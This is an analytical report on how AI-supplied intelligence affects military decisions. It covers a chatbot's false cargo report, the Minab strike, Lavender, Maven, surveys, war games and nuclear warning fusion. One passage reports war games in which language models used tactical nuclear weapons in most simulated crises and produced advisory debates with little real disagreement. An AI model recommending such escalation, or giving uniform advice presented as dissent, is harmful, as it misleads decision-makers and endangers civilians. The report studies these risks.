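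Analysts did consider rival explanations for some of the evidence. Most agencies thought Iraq's aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium, while experts at the Energy Department thought they were for rockets, and the estimate recorded the disagreement. But hardly anyone proposed the broader alternative that Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons but wanted Iran to think he might still have them. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the failure, argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have led them to the truth.

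There is therefore good evidence of confirmation bias in this case, and automation bias played no part. More time did not help much, because analysts used it to add evidence for an explanation they already accepted.

### What inquiries can and cannot establish

Investigators already know how an event ended when they begin an inquiry. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an outcome think it was more predictable than people who don't know it do. An investigator who knows that Flight 655 was an airliner will easily notice the officer who said "possible COMAIR", but that remark was harder to pick out in a room full of warnings about an F-14.

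Witnesses' memories also change. One of the Vincennes crew remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away. The ship's tapes showed that it reached this altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported a similar error in Crowe's first public account, which described the airliner as diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. Without the tapes, later studies might have treated the shootdown as a reasonable response to a diving aircraft.

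Most of these events also had several causes that each seemed sufficient to explain what happened. British investigators named eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and concluded that a working encrypted transponder alone would have prevented it. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes both the Vincennes and the Patriot losses to flaws in how the military acquires systems and develops software. That explanation is compatible with a psychological one, because a display that hides altitude makes a false belief harder to correct. Changing the display is also easier than changing how people think under fire.

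The larger difficulty is that successful decisions rarely lead to inquiries. Suppose 200 crews receive a false alarm and ten fire. Investigators may find that all ten failed to check a screen. If most of the other 190 also failed to check it, that does not explain why the ten fired. In the Gulf, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single air traffic centre in one week of July 1988, and the day before USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, USS Halsey warned off an Iranian F-14 without shooting. Nobody published a study of how warship crews weighed the alternatives in those cases.

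Learning from one failure can also encourage the opposite one. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark failed to defend the ship against an Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles killed 37 sailors. American commanders then received clearer authority to fire first, and the inquiry into Flight 655 listed the Stark among the influences on Rogers's decision.

Even complete tapes can't show whether an operator who said nothing had considered and dismissed the possibility of an airliner or had never considered it.

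## Reported failures of AI-assisted intelligence and targeting

In 2026, American forces struck an Iranian school and, in a separate incident, nearly boarded a Chinese ship. These are the two best-known failures linked to AI that year. The US military has published no findings on either, so most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials who talked to journalists. Outsiders can't check these accounts against recordings, whereas the Vincennes investigators could compare what the crew remembered with the ship's tapes.

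### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays CNN's account of the incident. An analyst in Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the official list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to format this conclusion as a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military.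 Just before the planned boarding, officials checked the underlying intelligence, discovered the mistake and stopped the operation.

Accounts differ slightly on where the report came from. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst worked for Special Operations Command and used information from its Pacific branch in Hawaii. Three senators later attributed the report itself to the Pacific branch.

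CNN's claims also have different amounts of support. ynet attributes all the details of the preparations to four sources, but the passage of CNN's article in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) divides them up:

| Claim | People who told CNN |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
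| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and one other |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying and, as The Straits Times notes, did not say where the ship was going. ynet says it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Nobody has published the analyst's question, the chatbot's answer or the explanations the analyst considered.

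Without those details, it is hard to say what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have invented the nuclear components or misread a genuine entry in the manifest. It may also have accurately repeated an intercepted message that was wrong, and an analyst reading the same message might have made the same mistake. The senators wrote of a "potential AI-hallucination". A hallucination is a statement that a language model makes without support from its sources, so the term fits only some of these possibilities.

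### Where each bias could have acted

Confirmation bias could have entered first through the analyst's question. A model asked "Could this cargo be for a nuclear weapons programme?" is more likely to look for nuclear uses than one asked "What could these items be for?", which calls for a list. Asking only about nuclear uses carries the same risk as the trick question in the experiment by Nitzl and colleagues. During a war with Iran, the analyst might well have expected nuclear parts and asked the narrower question, but may equally have had no theory before the chatbot suggested one.

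Automation bias could have led the analyst to accept the chatbot's answer. The officials who examined the report apparently found the error in the short time before the boarding, so contrary evidence was probably not hard to get, at least for people with their access. This is some evidence of bias, but establishing it would also require knowing how often the chatbot was right about cargo.

The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. According to the CNN passage on Slashdot, officials learned that AI had helped generate the report only when they looked into it. Until then, they presumably thought they were relying on a human analyst, so their attitudes to machines can't explain their trust. The West Point cadets gave more weight to a well-tested adviser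 than to one still in testing, but readers can't make that distinction if they don't know a machine was involved.

Hiding whether AI helped to write a report also makes checking less efficient. Suppose a command receives 1,000 reports. AI helped to write 100 of them, and 20 of those are wrong, as are 45 of the other 900. If the staff have time to check 100 reports and always recognise an error, they will find 20 errors by checking the AI-assisted ones. If they can't tell which those are and choose at random, they will find six or seven on average.

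By the time aircraft had taken off, many people had probably started to act as if the cargo was nuclear. Kruglanski's theory suggests that they would be reluctant to reopen the question, yet somebody did. Boarding a Chinese ship could have started a fight with a nuclear-armed country, and fear of a mistake that serious may have outweighed the wish for a settled answer. Or officials may check the intelligence before every boarding, in which case the safeguard worked, though very late. If the check happened only because one person had doubts, the next false report might get through.

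If CNN's sources are right, the ship episode is therefore good evidence that a chatbot's error can spread far through a military organisation. It is weak evidence that AI reduced the number of explanations anyone considered, since the analyst might have thought of machine tools or medical equipment and rejected them because of what the chatbot wrote.

### The senators' letter

Within days of CNN's story, three senators demanded investigations of the ship episode and the school strike. They were Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the committees for intelligence, the armed services and defence spending. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they asked Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access. They also asked whether AI-assisted targeting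 had caused other serious failures that the government had not disclosed.

The senators argued that agencies had put adopting AI quickly ahead of governing it. They criticised the withdrawal of National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 order on AI in national security. They wrote that no intelligence report sent to other agencies should contain AI-generated errors. Human analysts do not meet so strict a standard, and it would be more practical to compare AI-assisted reports with those written without AI. IANS points out that the material the senators released did not independently establish either failure. Their letter relied on the same press reports as everyone else.

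No inspector general appears to have announced an investigation in response by early December 2026, though some related work had already begun. *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war* (Brest, 2026) reported in June that the inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the US aid agency would review the whole war. A letter to Hegseth from Crow and Warren cites the Pentagon inspector general's May evaluation of how the department was carrying out its plan to reduce civilian harm.

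Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that an office responsible for supervising the Pentagon's use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, the month the war began. The figures come from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The vacancies make consistent checks less likely, though they don't show that anyone skipped a check on the ship report.

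### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood on the same block as buildings used by Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy, which Just Security describes as a lawful military target. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images and verified videos that a precision strike had severely damaged the school at about the same time as attacks on the naval base. A preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible.

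The reported death tolls differ, partly because some count only children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children, and Bloomberg's later investigation gives at least 123. For all deaths, the figures are:

- 157, from a United Nations mission, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)
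- 168, from the Iranian state broadcaster in PressTV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026)
- over 170, in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*
- at least 175, from Iran's ambassador to the UN, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*

The UN figure is probably the most reliable of these, since it comes from neither side in the war. If the UN and Bloomberg figures are both right, at most 34 of the dead were adults.

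The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, describes how the school came to be on a target list. The US had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and its replacement is years late.

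An American analyst had already recorded evidence for the correct explanation in 2019, so nobody in 2026 had to come up with it from scratch. Even if nobody in an organisation is closed-minded, it can lose an explanation because the people who decide never see it. The repeated reviews may have added false reassurance. If each reviewer started from the same database entry, several reviews could be little better than one, as with the three shifts that all worked from the first shift's list.

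Confirmation bias could also have affected the reviewers. A walled building beside a naval base can look like part of the base to someone who has just read that it is. A reviewer who looked for signs of a naval facility would find guards and military vehicles nearby even if the building was a school. But the reports don't describe what the reviewers looked at or how they interpreted it.

US commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind each target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but according to The Decoder, it remains unclear whether anyone started the vetting. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

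### The dispute over AI's part

Early reports about the strike on a school in Iran mostly cleared AI of blame. Officials told The New York Times in March that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and was probably a common kind of human error. The Washington Post (2026), which spoke to more than a dozen unnamed people, also reported a probable intelligence error. Former military officials gave Semafor a similar account, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026).

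Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places Minab in a longer history of targeting mistakes. A US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people in 2015, and another in 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified its targets. Such disasters can happen without a system that recommends targets, though such a system could still make them more frequent.

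Later reports gave AI a larger role. In September, Bloomberg published an investigation citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays the finding that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. The headline goes too far, since AI was one of four causes and the Pentagon has not published anything. But *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a summary in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, also mentions outdated data, satellite images and the Maven Smart System. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target.

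These accounts can all be true because they concern different stages of the error. The false classification of the building seems to have come from old records, and nobody has shown that AI created it. Maven could still have selected the building from those records and recommended it to a planner. The planner could then have trusted the recommendation too much, perhaps assuming that the system had checked it against recent information.

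The former general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes. That matters for legal and moral responsibility, but it isn't evidence against automation bias, which is a fault in human decisions.

Reports also differ on what the language model in the system did. The Decoder says that Claude, Anthropic's model, worked inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says that Claude did not directly create targets but helped to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. This may only be a difference in wording, but a suggested target already comes with an explanation of what a building is, which an officer given a point of interest would still have to work out.

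Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the most plausible case against AI. It argues that AI carried faulty intelligence into operations faster and on a larger scale, with fewer opportunities to verify it, whether or not AI produced it. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. The Arms Control Association cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. At that scale, if old records made one target in 1,000 a mistake, there would be about 13 mistakes.

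A rough calculation shows how fast targeting can reduce checking. The twenty-person unit described earlier reportedly did the work of a targeting cell of more than two thousand. In one 12-hour shift, two thousand people could spend 24 hours of work on each of 1,000 targets, while twenty people could spend about 14 minutes. However, planners often prepare targets long before a war, and nobody outside the military knows how long anyone spent on the school.

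Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven correctly identified fewer than 30%. These figures have little bearing on Minab, where the reported problem was a correctly located building with the wrong description.

Better evidence would come from comparing targets that Maven recommended with targets that people chose from the same database. If both groups contained the same share of mistakes, the database would be the main problem. If Maven's share was higher, investigators would need to find out whether its users checked less or the system chose worse candidates. The military may have the data for this comparison but has not released it.

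The Pentagon's inquiry into the Iran school strike has moved slowly. It began as an independent investigation in March and included interviews with people involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. That article relays a CNN report that the military had also delayed a separate review of the intelligence. On 13 July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported that lawmakers were demanding the inquiry's findings, in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. EconoTimes described the inquiry as still unpublished on 23 October. Some people have proposed new checks on targets, such as automatically comparing them with public maps.

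O'Connor also quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who thinks the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible and that leaders have confused speed with victory. If he is right, a tool can narrow a decision even when every target is correct, because its users focus on what to strike next and spend less time considering whether striking will work.

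### Lavender in Gaza

The accounts of Lavender, an Israeli system, describe human checks in more detail than those of Minab. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published the journalist Yuval Abraham's interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant and had marked as many as 37,000 people. Early in the war, the army reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred and found that about 90% were connected to Hamas. It then let officers rely on the list without examining the raw intelligence behind each name.

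One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The officers treated a woman's name as a sign of error because they believed Hamas's military wing had no women. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

If 10% of the marked people had no connection to Hamas, the list wrongly included about 3,700 people. If 200 of them were women, checking that each target was male would remove those 200 and leave 3,500, because the check could not distinguish a militant from a policeman, a relative or a man who had bought a militant's old phone. The officers' procedure tested one alternative explanation and ignored the common ones. If their account is accurate, this is the clearest reported case of a machine-assisted process that narrowed the explanations people examined.

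It is less clearly a case of bias in the officers. By their account, commanders had approved the procedure knowing about the 10%, so the officers may have been following a policy that accepted too many deaths. Stress may have made the policy easier to accept. One officer told The Guardian that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October, and that "the machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

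The Israeli army denied the central claims, saying that it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The Guardian then reported a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence colonel described using machine learning to find people who resembled known militants. The lecture is hard to reconcile with the army's claim that it used no such AI system, though the colonel also stressed that people made the decisions.

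Later reporting conflicts with parts of both accounts. In December 2024 the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin reported that the army had at first required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one when the war began. If officers followed that rule, they did more than check a target's sex. But she also reported a soldier's account that poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people without any intelligence from human sources. The army told her that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

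Practice may have differed between units and changed during the war, so six officers could be telling the truth even if their accounts don't describe the whole army. What an officer looked at before approving a name matters more than whether Lavender counts as an AI system or a database. Records of which files officers opened, and for how long, could largely establish what they looked at.

### Early use of Maven in Somalia and Syria

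A study of many strikes could avoid judging AI by its most notorious failures. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, compares civilian harm in Somalia before and after the US introduced Maven's image-recognition software there. The software arrived in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi reports that harm increased afterward and that there is no evidence the software reduced it.

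The second finding is easier to defend than the idea that Maven caused the increase. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, the Trump administration relaxed the limits on strikes in parts of Somalia. The US military counted 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. If the average strike had stayed equally dangerous to civilians, the increase in strikes alone would have raised civilian deaths by about 80% between 2017 and 2019. A fair comparison therefore requires the harm per strike.

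Even that figure could be misleading, because people recorded harm differently over time. The US military first acknowledged killing civilians in its Somali air strikes in April 2019, after an investigation by Amnesty International. If researchers search harder for victims of later strikes, those strikes will look more harmful than earlier ones.

Shabibi also notes that the number of strikes in which Maven's algorithms helped remains classified. Suppose 20% of strikes harm civilians without Maven and 30% with it, but the military uses it in only a third of strikes. The overall rate would rise to about 23%. If Maven instead halved the risk in those strikes, the overall rate would fall to about 17%. With around 60 strikes a year, chance alone can easily move the rate by five points in either direction, so comparing overall rates could miss a serious danger or a real benefit.

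Researchers could learn more if the US released a list of the strikes that used Maven. They could also compare Somalia with parts of Yemen, where the administration relaxed its rules at about the same time, if the military did not introduce Maven there too. Neither the list nor the comparison would show how many explanations a commander considered before a strike.

Shabibi describes one strike that raises that question unusually clearly. During the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm.

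By this account, the software found something people had overlooked. But detecting a vehicle doesn't reveal who is inside or why they are there. The commander had to supply that explanation minutes into a dangerous raid, and "men coming to defend al-Baghdadi" would have come to mind more readily than "farm workers going home". The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

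## Interviews, surveys and war games: how decision-makers receive AI-supplied intelligence

A minister or commander usually sees an AI system's output only after several other people have handled it. An analyst interprets the output and writes a report, which a briefer may then shorten to a few sentences. At each step someone can drop the source, the confidence level or the explanations that the analyst rejected. If a warning about a classifier's accuracy has to pass through four people, and each of them keeps it 80% of the time, it will reach the minister in only about 41% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even if nobody meant to hide it.

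### What the analyst knows about the machine

In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) looked at how the US Air Force combines different kinds of intelligence to find and track targets. They advise analysts to learn the limits of an AI system's training data so that they can anticipate its errors. Analysts could then warn leaders about those limits when they report their judgments.

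Warren and colleagues also recommend that organisations be selective about adopting tools, because staff are tired of new ones, and plan for the skills analysts may lose as AI takes over some of their work. This advice is based partly on a risk assessment of a hypothetical AI system, and doesn't show how often analysts miss errors.

The essay on generative AI in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* warns that junior analysts, who learn partly by arguing with their mentors, may do less of this when a model helps write their drafts. A mentor who asks "Why couldn't it be an exercise?" keeps the analyst considering an explanation that the report might otherwise leave out. The essay offers no data on this, and junior analysts who use a model might equally think of more alternatives, as the physicians who used AMIE did.

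### Reducing many measures to one rating

In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) followed intelligence judgments from analysts to senior officials. They did the research at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. Thirty analysts, assessment staff and other officials took part in interviews and focus groups. The study also included an exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a threat to an election, using invented results from a machine-learning classifier.

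Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the technical information in stages. The analyst would start with several measures, such as the model's error rates and the origin of its training data, and reduce them to two: how accurate the model is and how consistent it has been. These would then be combined into a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help the analyst choose a term from the Probability Yardstick, a British scale on which "likely" means a chance of roughly 55% to 75%, and state how much confidence the judgment deserves.

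Busy ministers need something as short as a single rating. One interviewee thought a report had failed if it "requires any skill and interpretation on the part of a reader". But a single rating can hide which kind of error a classifier tends to make, which is what a leader most needs to know. For example, one classifier might rarely raise a false alarm but miss half of all real threats, while another catches nearly every threat but is wrong in half its alarms. Both might be rated "medium". The leader should take an alarm from the first seriously and be reassured when the second raises none, but can't tell from the rating which classifier the analyst used.

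A rating also leaves out the other possible explanations. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a convoy is preparing an attack at 60%. If the other 40% is an exercise, the leader might ask an attaché to call the army concerned. If it is a deception to distract from an attack elsewhere, sending reinforcements to this border could be a serious mistake. The analyst would be correct to say "likely" in both cases, but the leader needs to know the less likely explanation to decide what to do next.

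Hughes and colleagues recommend giving every leader a plain-language report and letting those who want more ask for a technical annex on the AI system's performance and limits. They also recommend short expert briefings before high-stakes meetings. An agency could use the same annexes to record rejected explanations and the reasons for rejecting them. But a leader who has heard only a confident summary may see no reason to ask for the annex.

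### How senior officials reacted

In the election exercise, the 16 officials questioned the AI-supplied intelligence much more closely than officials usually question other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with results that nobody could explain, and they wanted supporting evidence from sources they could interpret. A minority asked how the developers had trained and tested the model. The officials would have used its results to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes decision.

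They generally trusted AI more to detect an event than to determine its cause. In the convoy example, they would believe the software's count of forty lorries but doubt its label "preparation for attack". This distinction is sensible because anyone with the photographs can check the count but not the intentions behind the convoy.

The officials' behaviour was closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, but the exercise can't establish either. The exercise used invented results, so there was no record of the classifier's accuracy to show whether the officials trusted it too little. They also knew that AI was the subject and that researchers were watching, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge may have changed their behaviour.

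The discussion may have excluded some explanations. Officials who understood the technology led it, and those who knew less couldn't join parts of it. One said they "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". Such a person might know the country behind the threat well and have a better explanation for it, but say nothing while colleagues discuss error rates.

Participants in the study generally thought that most finished reports needed to say little more than that AI had been used. Hughes and colleagues add that minor uses may need no label at all. One interviewee warned that details about a tool could lead decision-makers to give it too much weight and neglect other sources. That is a reasonable argument for not mentioning a translation program, but it is much weaker when AI supplied the explanation, as it reportedly did in the false report about the Chinese ship.

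### What officers say they trust

Military officers also express conditional trust in AI. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate invented examples whose features vary at random, so that a researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Each officer rated nine examples of military AI, which differed in nine features. The table converts their five-point ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust):

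| Feature of the AI system | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Substantial precision | 0.62 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Human and machine share control | 0.68 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when international rules governed it. Their trust did not clearly depend on whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology. Lushenko concludes that the results contradict claims that service members defer to machines uncritically.

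That conclusion fits the officers' stated attitudes, but it is less secure when applied to intelligence advice. The officers read about the army using a "new AI-enabled military technology" in a large war, so many may have pictured a weapon or a sensor rather than an intelligence assessment. They were also told how many civilians had died, whereas a leader deciding whether to believe a warning doesn't yet know the consequences. A leader could know about precision in advance, and increasing it from moderate to maximum raised trust by 0.11, or less than half a point on the original five-point scale.

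Stated distrust also does not show how someone will act. The West Point cadets doubted AI's accuracy more than the public did, yet they still followed some wrong advice. One of Lushenko's officers wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is". Taken literally, that attitude would lead to algorithm aversion even with a very accurate system, but the same officer might accept the system's answer after two nights without sleep. Lushenko notes that his survey did not recreate the anxiety and tiredness of a crisis.

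### War games with human teams and language models

War games come closer to showing what people do under pressure. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 people with national security expertise play in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait and had to recommend how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the weapon's accuracy as high or low, and whether its crew had much or little training.

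Neither difference had a detectable effect on what the human teams recommended. This seems to conflict with Lushenko's survey, in which precision mattered. People may say accuracy is important but pay less attention to it when they must also consider an aircraft carrier, Chinese boats and the president's priorities. However, members of a team influence one another, so the experiment produced 48 independent results, not 214. With about 24 teams at each level of accuracy, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

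Lamparth and colleagues also asked three language models to simulate teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of what a current model would recommend.

The simulated discussions are more relevant to the range of explanations analysts consider. When a model wrote out a debate between six advisers, the advisers hardly disagreed. The models' choices did not change significantly even when the researchers described the advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A leader who used such a model to hear opposing arguments would have received essentially one opinion, attributed to six advisers. Current models may write better debates, but an agency should test this before relying on them for dissent.

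Models have also played against each other in simulated nuclear crises, which Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). They used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, though full-scale nuclear war was rare. Because the games had no human players, they could show what a model might recommend but not whether a leader would accept it. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said that militaries already use such systems for "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists". If so, a model could affect a decision by keeping a nuclear strike on the agenda, even if leaders rejected its advice at first.

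US Air Force exercises offer the best evidence from this kind of research that AI can add possibilities. Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, reports that in one exercise machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and gave 30 times as many options as human-only teams. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives a more cautious account of the Air Force's tests.

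The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes a later exercise. The best AI system produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of them were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. This comparison favours the machine because it sets the best system against typical human performance, but the gap is large. These were plans for action, not explanations of what an enemy was doing. If an officer has misread a feint as an attack, thirty good plans for meeting the attack will not correct the mistake. A longer list of plans could even hide it, because the officer would seem to have considered many possibilities.

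### What role-play can show

None of the games described so far compared how leaders interpret an event with and without an AI adviser. Some other games put AI on the opposing side. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports randomised games from 2023 that varied what experienced players knew about a rival's use of AI. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI-run Russian team for five turns, which represented about 24 hours. An AI opponent might widen players' ideas about the enemy by making a move they hadn't expected, but it doesn't advise them.

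Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, proposes games to fill this gap. Researchers would simplify a crisis enough to run it dozens or hundreds of times, giving some teams AI advice and others none. Traditional games are richer but harder to repeat, and after a single game, nobody can tell whether a team overlooked an explanation because of the AI, a forceful general, or chance.

Even a single game can show how a decision developed. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that how players decide is as valuable as what they decide. A recording could show who first suggested that an adversary's activity might be an exercise, how the others responded, and whether the players dropped the idea when the AI's assessment arrived. Interviews can't recover this reliably, because people forget explanations they considered for only a few seconds. But players know that nobody will die,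 which may make them more willing to take risks and to question the AI.

### Minutes to judge a nuclear warning

Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Arms Control Association, 2025) that leaders who plan to launch on warning, before enemy missiles land, may have only minutes to question a report of a nuclear attack and decide what to do. In other crises they might have days or weeks.

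Shanahan's main concern is false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he thought AI was almost certain to enter the intelligence and conventional military systems around them. An error could then pass from an image classifier to a summary and on to a briefing. If the leader didn't know that AI had contributed, scepticism like that of the British officials would offer no protection.

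He therefore wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. This is stricter than the labelling that Hughes and colleagues propose for ordinary intelligence, but the consequences of a mistake justify it. Disclosure helps only if someone can act on it. A president with six minutes left would learn very little from being told that AI contributed to the assessment, but might decide differently if told that the satellite and radar reports come from the same software.

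Research on a different technology gives some support to the worry about confidence. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, which used war games to study cyber threats to nuclear command systems, emphasises the role of confidence and possibly misplaced certainty in stability, rather than uncertainty and fear. An AI assessment that made leaders too sure of themselves could be dangerous even if it made them calmer.

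An undergraduate thesis tested how people respond to an AI warning in a situation like Petrov's. Its 113 participants judged five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with one minute and 45 seconds for each. They saw 25 warning indicators and decided whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Some also saw what they believed was an AI system's assessment. In the last crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but this assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first.

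| Group | Launched a strike in the last crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI assessment | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had clearly failed in one of the first four | 9.1% |

The pattern fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency, but the groups were small. The percentages match 3 of 34, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44 people, so the main difference is about eight people. Most participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same assessment from a human adviser, so participants may have been responding to confident advice of any kind. The launch figures also don't show which explanations participants considered.

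The best reply to Shanahan's concern is that AI could also expose false alarms, and he accepts that better early warning might make nuclear crises more stable. Software that combines reports from several sensors could show immediately that a satellite has reported missiles but radar has found none. Suppose the chance of an attack on a particular night is 1 in 100,000, and that a satellite system and a radar system each detect 99% of attacks and each raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000.

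| What the sensors report | Which explanation is more likely |
|---|---|
| Satellite alarm, no radar report yet | False alarm, by about 100 to 1 |
| Satellite alarm, radar finds nothing | False alarm, by about 10,000 to 1 |
| Both raise an alarm, and their errors are independent | Attack, by about 10 to 1 |
| Both raise an alarm, but a fault in shared software makes them do so falsely on one night in 10,000 | False alarm, by about 10 to 1 |

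The second row shows the benefit of fusion. Radar can detect missiles only once they have risen above its horizon, so this check takes time. Software that reported the result immediately would leave the leader more time to think. The last two rows show how fusion could create false confidence. The leader might see the same message, "confirmed by two systems", in both cases, although the odds of an attack differ by a factor of 100. Even with independent sensors, if a report were ten times as likely to be true as false, a leader who acted on it would have a 9% chance of responding to an attack that never happened.

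Fusion is therefore safest when it keeps the sensors' reports separate and shows leaders where the reports disagree. Merging them into one probability removes the evidence that could reveal a shared fault. Leaders also have to use the time fusion saves for checking. If an assessment arrives three minutes sooner, they have three more minutes to look for another explanation, but a military that expects faster decisions may launch earlier instead.

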